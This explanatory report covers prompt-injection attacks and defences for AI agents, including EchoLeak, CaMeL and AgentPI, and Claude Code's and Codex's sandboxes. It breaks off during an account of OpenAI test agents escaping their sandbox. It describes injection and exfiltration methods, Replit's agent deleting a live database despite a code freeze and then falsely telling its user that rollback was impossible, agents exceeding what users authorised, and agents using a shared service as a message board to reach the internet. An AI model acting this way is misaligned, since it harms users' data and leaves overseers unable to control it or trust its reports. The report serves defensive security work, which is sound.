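Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against users who want something harmful. When an assistant reads email, shared files and web pages, the attacker may instead be a stranger who hid instructions in a document that the user only wants summarized. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the assistant. It is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

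The assistant usually works with its user's permissions, so an attacker who redirects it can use them too. The attacker can steal the user's files or make the assistant do something the user never intended, such as send colleagues a link to a fake login page. That message passes the usual checks for forged senders because it comes from the user's account. Many injections do no damage, and Microsoft counts one as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact of this sort.

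The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Anthropic says it ran into a version of this problem after its phishing exercise in February 2026. Staff posted the malicious prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a recognisable string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

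### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, and it can read the emails and files that its user can read. On 11 June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. An outsider could have extracted internal messages, spreadsheets and chats by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

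Copilot was not unprotected. *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Sanjay Gujral, lists three safeguards that were in place:

- a classifier that looked for prompt injection in what Copilot read
- a filter that removed certain content, such as external links, from its replies
- a browser rule that stopped Copilot's window from loading material from unapproved sites

The first two are guardrails, and the browser rule works like an egress control. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed at all of them. He described the flaw as a chain of vulnerabilities, so closing one gap might have stopped this attack. It would not have fixed what Gruss considers the basic design flaw, that agents process trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

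Copilot could read the files because the employee already had permission to read them, but an outsider's email could direct how Copilot used that permission. Under the rule that David C of the National Cyber Security Centre repeats, Copilot's privileges would have dropped to those of the sender, who had none, while it processed the email.

Aim found the flaw in January 2025, after about three months of studying how Copilot worked. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, and Aim withheld its research until Microsoft had finished. Gruss considered five months very long for such a fix. He thought it took that long partly because the flaw was new, so Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

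Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products before any customers were affected, and that customers did not need to do anything. It also promised further layers of defence, but did not explain in its statement what it had changed. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. CISA also rates the attack as one that criminals could automate and its technical impact as total, so the high severity reflects what could have happened. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, the company could repair it for everyone at once, but outsiders have to rely largely on Microsoft's word that nobody used the flaw.

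### Why filters struggle

Ordinary email is full of instructions. "Please send the signed lease to our new office by Friday" could come from a landlord or from a thief. A filter can't tell from the text whether the sender is entitled to ask or whether the user wants the assistant to comply. Nor can it look for a particular subject, as a classifier for chemical weapons can, because an injected instruction can be about anything.

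Filters still catch many injections. Microsoft trained its Prompt Shields classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new techniques appear. It also ran a public contest in which more than 800 people stress-tested defences against prompt injection, and released over 370,000 prompts from the contest for further research. But Microsoft describes Prompt Shields as probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Microsoft says that detecting injections with certainty is "still an open research challenge".

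Published scores probably overstate how well such defences work. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences, and found that 14 of the attack papers used automated methods to search for effective text. The defence papers mostly tested against attacks that people had written from templates, so a filter could score well on familiar patterns without being tested against an attacker who searches for unfamiliar ones.

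When a defence correctly detects an injection, the deployer must also decide what to discard. Only six of the 41 defences act on a passage or anything smaller. Many of the others separate instructions from data throughout the input, and 17 act on a whole message or the model's entire context. If a supplier's email contains a delivery date and an injected line, blocking the whole email protects the user but loses the date. If a harmless email is blocked by mistake, the user loses the date and gains no protection.

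A deployer can also mark untrusted text instead of judging it. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, has three modes. The simplest puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text, the second inserts a special character between all the words, and the third converts the text into a standard encoding that the model can read but that looks nothing like the user's request. In each mode, the system prompt tells the model not to obey instructions inside the marked text. Marking makes the untrusted text much easier to distinguish, but the model may still obey instructions inside it, just as a model trained on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy may still violate the ranking it learned.

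Other checks examine the inside of the model. Microsoft's researchers built TaskTracker, which checks the model's activations for signs that it has drifted from its task. In many of its products, Anthropic runs "prompt injection probes" on tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic accepts the delay this causes because checking afterwards is nearly useless. Once an injected instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

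### How often injections succeed

Anthropic's May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7 show prompt injections succeeding in about 0.1% of single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures followed rapid improvement. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Both sets of figures come from Gray Swan benchmarks, but not necessarily the same one.

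An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. In tests of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026, all 200 attempts to attack a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

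The September 2026 results for Fable 5.1 include a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks from public competitions that had worked against several models. The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and in 1.0% of cases after 15 attempts. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, the success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection probes, so the probes didn't affect the comparison.

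Benchmarks of this kind go out of date quickly. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers had beaten it in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on an earlier version, and Fable 5 in 2.8%. The September version had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Gray Swan tested the Claude models under somewhat different conditions. The attack success rates were then 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5.

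An average can also hide one very effective attack. If one attack in a thousand worked every time and the rest never did, the average success rate per attempt would be 0.1%, but an attacker with the working one could send it to everyone.

For this reason Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that adapt. Gray Swan's tool, Shade, uses reinforcement learning, search and human advice to improve its attacks, and it trains on the same scenarios later used to test it. For browsers, Anthropic instead reused attacks that had worked against Opus 4.7. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The added safeguards are the injection probes and, in the browser test, an action check.

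| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with them | Scenarios broken despite them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic calls the Shade tests' threat model deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and each failed attempt makes detection more likely. However, a patient attacker can practise on their own copy of a product. Aim's three months with Copilot were roughly this kind of preparation.

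Much of Fable 5.1's vulnerability to injected instructions in coding came from another safeguard. In the test with the stronger attacker, its cybersecurity classifier passed about 64% of requests to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The classifier may have passed the most aggressive injections to Opus 4.8, so the two models' results aren't fully comparable. The handovers made no difference on the fixed benchmark. Still, a safeguard against malicious users seems to have made other users more vulnerable to injection by passing their requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

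The browser result is the most encouraging in the table, although those attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the mail

If some injections will always succeed, a deployer can try to prevent them from doing harm. Microsoft compares this to the way operating systems limit the damage from memory errors that programmers fail to prevent. Its customers can label sensitive documents so that Copilot won't summarise them. After an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a way to leak data from one of its products, Microsoft blocked that route in software and looked for similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

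Microsoft calls these measures deterministic because they work whether or not the model follows the injected instructions, but each one closes only a particular route. Gruss argued that a lasting solution would need either many such controls or a new design that keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design of the second sort, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides an agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program one step at a time. One model writes the plan, using only the user's request. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies rules before every tool call.

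Suppose a user asks, "Send Priya the total from the plumber's latest invoice." Priya is in the user's address book, and the plumber's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

1. The planning model sees the request but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that looks up Priya's address, fetches the plumber's latest email, has the reading model find the total, and sends that total to Priya.
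2. The interpreter runs the first two steps. It records that the address came from the user's contacts and that the email came from outside. The planning model never receives the email.
3. The reading model gets the email and looks for the total. The hidden instruction may well confuse it, but it cannot forward anything without a tool. Whatever it returns keeps the record of having come from the plumber's email.
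4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the rule for outgoing mail. If the rule says that recipients must come from the user or the user's contacts, Priya qualifies and the message goes out.

Suppose the user had instead asked the agent to send the total to the address given in the plumber's email. The plan would be just as simple, but the recipient would come from untrusted text. The interpreter would therefore block the message or ask the user to approve it. It can't distinguish an innocent request from a harmful one, so some legitimate tasks need an extra step.

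Anthropic's experience with teams of agents shows why it helps to record where data came from. One agent can read risky material and pass on a few facts instead of the raw text, which is safer. But Anthropic warns that if the main agent trusts those facts more because they came from another agent, an attacker has a new way to attack. In CaMeL, a fact from a stranger's email still counts as coming from a stranger after the reading model has processed it.

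If the interpreter and its rules are correct, the design guarantees that nothing in the email can add a step to the plan or choose a different tool, however persuasive the text is and however often the attacker tries. No classifier can offer this guarantee, which doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

CaMeL does not ensure that the answer is true. The plumber's email can state a false total, or an injected line can make the reading model return the wrong number. That error is a nuisance if Priya only files the figure, but expensive if the plan then pays it. Rules about tool calls also cannot catch a misleading summary, because the model can write one without calling a tool.

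The guarantee also depends on how good the rules are. A rule that lets the agent send any file to any contact would let it email a file to a contact whose account a criminal controls. Data can also leak without anybody sending it. In Microsoft's example, an attacker who can see whether an agent has used a certain tool learns one bit of information each time. CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so it would plan from a prompt that the user had pasted in from a phishing email, as in Anthropic's exercise. Network limits that stop data from leaving would still help in that case.

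Building an agent this way takes more work than adding a filter. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, CaMeL is the only one that needs a code interpreter. They count seven that require large changes to the agent's structure, such as designs with two models. About half of the 41 can be added to an existing agent from outside.

### AgentPI: when the task depends on the document

Wang and colleagues' criticism of existing benchmarks applies to designs like CaMeL. In all five benchmarks they examined, the user's request fully specifies the task, so a planner that never sees a document is at no disadvantage.

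Many real requests depend on content the planner cannot see. If a user says, "Read the landlord's email and do what he asks," a planner that cannot see the email cannot work out what steps to take. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, and they judge that 34 of the 41 defences can handle them only with help from a person or not at all. They place CaMeL among the defences that support only fully specified tasks.

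A plan can allow for some of this. For "book a taxi if the meeting is in town, otherwise a train", the planner could write both branches and let the interpreter choose after the reading model has found the location. But the planner can't prepare for an instruction in an email it hasn't read. Letting it read the email would solve this but remove the separation that protects the planner.

To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of task that depend on what the agent reads and a matching attack for each. They tested eight defences on it. Four change the text the model receives: delimiters around untrusted text, paraphrasing, an added warning, and the "sandwich" method, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The other four control what the agent does. The tool filter limits the available tools, Progent applies written permissions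 to each action, Task Shield checks whether an action serves the user's request, and Melon tests actions using extra calls to a model.

The table shows how the two strictest defences, Progent and Melon, did on each type of task.

| What the task requires | What the attacker tries to change | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool that the user named | The choice of tool | Near zero |
| Copying a detail, such as an account number, into the next action | The detail | Still high |
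| Choosing between two courses of action based on a fact | The fact | Still high |
| Calculating or comparing, such as finding the lowest price | The reasoning | Still high |
| Following the instructions in a document that the user chose | The limits of what the user meant | Near zero |

The pattern makes sense because these defences check whether the agent may use a tool, and a payment to the wrong account uses the same permitted tool as a payment to the right one. CaMeL records where data came from, so a rule could require the user's approval whenever an account number comes from an email. This record would help less with a false fact. If the user has asked the agent to rely on an email for a meeting's location, the email is the proper source, and the interpreter has no other information to compare it with. Wang and colleagues based their criticism of CaMeL on its design and did not test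 it.

The costs were as uneven as the protection. Time and input are relative to an agent with no defence.

| Defence | Time taken | Text the model had to read |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 105% | 107% |
| Delimiters | 94% | 97% |
| Paraphrasing | 97% | 101% |
| Added warning | 95% | 103% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% |
| Melon | 192% | 213% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% |

The agent ran faster with Progent than with no defence at all because Progent stopped many tasks early, including legitimate ones. Progent's score for usefulness without any attack fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Delimiters and paraphrasing left the agent about as useful as before but gave almost no protection. Task Shield and Melon slow the agent down because they need additional model calls.

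All of these results come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A newer model would probably resist more of the attacks unaided, so the success rates are a poor guide to how an agent running on Fable 5.1 would do. The delays should apply better to newer models, since extra calls take time with any model. False facts in a source that the user has told the agent to trust should also remain a problem.

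Some designs try to keep CaMeL's tracking without fixing the whole plan in advance. FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, labels information as trusted or untrusted and prevents untrusted data from triggering sensitive actions, while the agent still chooses each step as it goes. Wang and colleagues include it among the seven defences that can handle context-dependent tasks without a person's help, though they did not test it either. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), says that most agents then in use relied on either a defensive system prompt or a handwritten list of what to allow.

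## Replit and Claude Code: from permission prompts to sandboxes

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

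By SaaStr's count, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, so the instruction was hard to misread. After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demonstration, though the data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

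When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. Models generate such explanations the same way they generate any other text, so this one may not describe what happened. The platform's design explains more. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, which Lemkin did not know. An agent that was supposed to be experimenting could therefore delete live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction. OWASP's bank chatbot has the same weakness if its transfer limit exists only in the prompt.

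Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within days the company began giving each app separate databases for development and live data, "to prevent this categorically", Masad wrote in a post quoted by The Stack. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the company's documentation on backups, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Once the user lets the agent build again, instructions are still the only protection for anything the database separation doesn't cover.

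Under Replit's current rules, the agent cannot modify the live database directly and reads it through a read-only copy. It can still change the live database indirectly, because publishing the app applies any structural changes the agent has made to the development database, such as removing a column. Replit warns the user which changes could delete data, lets them try the changes on a copy of the live database, and waits for approval. The user can still make the wrong decision, but only has to decide once per release.

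### Asking before each step

At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but needed the user's permission to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic thought this simple safeguard was workable because most users were developers, who can usually tell what a command will do.

Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are presumably harmless and a careful reader might approve just as many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives stronger evidence, reporting that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval. Users evidently do object to things they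 have read, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

Anthropic then tested people's attention to permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

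Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic wanted to offer instead, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%.

Developers may be more careful with their own files than the testers were, since the testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

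Frequent permission requests also led people to remove the safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that approve certain shell commands, many of them broad enough to cover almost any command. According to Anthropic, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. They had stopped checking each step and watched for trouble instead, which works only if they notice it in time.

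### A sandbox for shell commands

In October 2025 Anthropic added an optional sandbox to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code can run commands in the sandbox without asking, and that these commands can change files in the project folder and contact approved addresses. Claude Code asks the user for permission when a command needs access beyond those limits. In Anthropic's own use, this reduced permission requests by 84%.

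The sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. If it limited only file access, a misdirected agent could send out anything it could read. If it limited only network access, the agent could alter other programs on the computer and reach the network through them.

The 84% figure measures interruptions rather than safety, and Anthropic documents several gaps in the sandbox. As of October 2026, it is off by default. It covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files, which follow permission rules instead. Some connected tools run with the user's full access. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment.

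Two of the defaults also favour convenience. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can retry it outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, but in the mode that skips permission checks it runs automatically. Administrators can turn off both the fallback and the retry. Anthropic probably leaves them on because developers whose tools keep breaking inside the sandbox may stop using it.

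### Auto mode

Auto mode, an action check that takes over most of the user's approvals, followed in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company of the kind it is meant to prevent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared code project. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", because the agent is trying to complete the task but goes beyond what the user has authorised.

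Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent search and read files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. The same model checks the action again only if the first decision is to block, and this time it reasons before deciding.

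Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 simulated attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated exfiltration missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick judgement, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also allows some actions that the quick judgement had correctly flagged. The complete system misses about 17% of overeager actions, though with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

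A wrongful block does the user little harm because it does not end the task. Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into allowing a bad action, and stops instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it. But the classifier also has no record of where a detail came from, such as whether Claude looked up or made up the number of a job it is trying to cancel. Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool results, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. When the researchers instead left only the tool calls, hiding the user's messages too,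 the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook the user's request for consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Lemkin's code freeze would have been an easier case, because the classifier would have had his repeated warnings as well as the command to delete data. It would probably have blocked the command, but a separate database would have protected the live data even if the classifier had failed.

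Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code on 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By August the classifier had more information about the consequences of an action. Before an action runs, it is now given details such as what unsaved work a command could discard or whether an upload's destination is public. Anthropic had also added a category of actions, including exfiltration, that the classifier is designed never to approve. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested these changes with simulated attacks on real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

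Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Claude caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own modes and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

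### What enforces the limits

Unlike auto mode, which has to judge each action correctly, a sandbox depends on the software that enforces its limits. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Both rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program needs to open a file or a network connection. The kernel blocks anything outside the limits and applies the same limits to any programs that a command starts. This causes little delay and lets the agent work directly with the user's files and tools. But the agent shares the kernel with the rest of the computer, so a serious flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape the sandbox.

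OpenAI had to build its own equivalent for the Windows version of Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that blocked network access by changing settings that developers' tools normally follow. Malicious code could ignore those settings, and so could a legitimate program that handled its own connections. The Windows firewall could enforce a block, but it could not distinguish Codex's commands from the user's. OpenAI therefore created a separate Windows account to run the commands and had the firewall block that account. As a result, installation is more complicated and requires an administrator's permission.

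A container gives a program its own view of files and running processes, but usually still uses the host computer's kernel. gVisor, which Anthropic adds for claude.ai, handles most of the program's requests itself, so the program has less direct contact with the host's kernel.

A virtual machine goes further by simulating a whole computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates the simulated computer from the real one. Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine. According to Anthropic, two of the six main isolation measures around that machine operate from outside it and would keep working even if an agent took complete control of the system inside. Wiesen rejected Microsoft's ready-made virtual machine for Codex because Codex needs to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and because the home edition of Windows does not include that virtual machine.

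Controlling outbound traffic requires a checkpoint that the code cannot bypass. Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against a list of approved ones. In the version Anthropic documented in May 2026, the proxy did not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, so data could leak through an approved site that accepts uploads from anyone, such as GitHub. Companies that need stricter control can install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

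In the web version of Claude Code, the user's credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the agent has only a restricted credential for use with a proxy. To save code to GitHub, the agent sends a request to the proxy, which checks details such as whether the agent is using the permitted branch, then adds the real credential. The agent can still misuse its access to that branch.

### claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork

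Anthropic chose the isolation for each product partly according to how well its users could supervise an agent.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Member of the public | Software developer | Office worker |
| What the agent's code can reach | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers | The developer's project, and more with approval | Folders that the user selects |
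| Main isolation | Container with gVisor | Optional operating-system sandbox | Virtual machine |
| Main cost | No access to files on the user's computer | Someone or something has to judge risky commands | Slower start and less visibility for security staff |

An office worker cannot reasonably judge a shell command, so Cowork's limits have to work without the user's help. Users can also choose whether Cowork can only read a folder, read and write to it, or read and write but not delete. The last option would prevent the simplest version of what happened to Lemkin, although an agent that can overwrite a file can still destroy its contents.

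In Cowork's first design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product stopped working and Claude could not help the user fix the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent out, so that only the code it runs stays in the virtual machine. The company considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach. Anthropic also moved out connected tools installed on the user's computer, partly because some need to work with other programs there. It now treats these tools like any other software a user installs.

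In *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July that experts had shown Cowork getting past even this kind of isolation to reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

### Codex as a contrast

OpenAI made the opposite choice about defaults. According to its *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's computer normally runs commands in an operating-system sandbox with no network access. The recommended setting for a project under version control lets the agent edit files and run commands within the project, while read-only access is recommended elsewhere. Even in a project it can edit, the agent cannot alter the folders that hold the version history and Codex's own settings. This makes mistaken edits easier to undo and makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own limits.

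The cloud version of Codex also runs a set-up stage before the agent starts. This stage can use the network and any passwords it needs to install software. Codex then removes the passwords, and the agent works offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

These defaults are inconvenient for a developer whose work depends on the network. If that developer turns on network access for a local session without also turning on Codex's egress proxy, commands can contact any address. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a narrower policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

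Codex also has an optional counterpart to auto mode, called Auto-review, in which a second agent decides on approval requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as requests to leave the sandbox. Ordinary commands inside the sandbox run without this review. If the reviewing agent fails or takes too long, the requested action does not run.

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two checks. In 720 attempts with hidden instructions, no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap came from the models, since without such checks only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review thus stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released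 a newer version.

### The failures Anthropic published

Willison (2026) complained that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes in enough detail for outsiders to judge how far to trust them, and praised Anthropic for doing so. Anthropic's account includes four failures, each with a different cause.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder, but it processed some of the folder's contents before asking. In the most direct case, the project's settings could start a program, so a developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could run the stranger's code without approving it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings. Developers still have to decide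 correctly whether to trust the project.

In a phishing exercise in February 2026, Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's remedy is to restrict both file access and outgoing network traffic. Claude Code can do both, but the user has to turn the sandbox on, and in the version Anthropic documented that May, sandboxed commands could read most of the computer unless the user restricted them further. The proxy would normally prompt the user before connecting to an unfamiliar address, but an employee who trusted the email might well approve the connection. Auto mode's newer ban on exfiltration should make such an upload less likely, provided the classifier recognises it as exfiltration.

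Cowork's egress control failed differently, by letting a user's documents go to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. This was possible because approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued to that Cowork session, so an attacker's credential no longer works. The proxy had to go inside the virtual machine because Cowork's requests look the same as any other customer's once they reach Anthropic's servers. The fix covers only Anthropic's own address, so any other approved site that accepts uploads needs a similar check.

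Anthropic noticed that the established components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, had held up, while the proxy it had written itself had failed. Even when a sandbox's components work, an agent inside can still affect the rest of the computer through the files it writes. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Pillar Security found in July 2026 that trusted programs outside the sandboxes of Codex and three other coding agents could act on files the agents had written inside.

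The remaining failure results directly from strong isolation. Many companies install security software that watches programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. That software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but it cannot monitor what happens inside. As of May 2026, Anthropic let administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards. Administrators could use the logs to investigate an incident, but they did not have the live monitoring they had for other programs.

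## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a sandbox without the other layers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it ran them without the safeguards its customers get. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents had no classifiers to block dangerous hacking, no production system prompt and no Auto-review, the action check from Codex. Containing them therefore depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

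There was a good reason to leave out the classifiers. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, the model gets a known flaw in real software and has to produce a working attack. A classifier built to stop such attacks would end most runs early, and the score would measure the classifier instead of the model. Companies need to know how a model scores without safeguards to decide which ones it should have at release. This reason applies less well to the system prompt, which can include an instruction to stay inside the test environment without making the assigned task harder.

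Two models took part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that was running with reduced safeguards.

Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access, but could install software packages from a shared internal service. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that this is now a common way to build a sandbox. Agents need packages to do useful work, and a controlled internal source seems safer than the open internet. The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in the package service.

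### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to get online through the shared service and failed. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

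On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

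The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy use of the service crashed it late on 4 July. This time the responders recognised an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found. But the incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a rebuilt copy of the service.

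Detection had worked on 27 June, since people knew within a day that agents were misusing the service, but the decision that followed failed. Unlike a check that blocks an action automatically, an alert protects nothing unless whoever is on call decides to act on it.

### The intrusion

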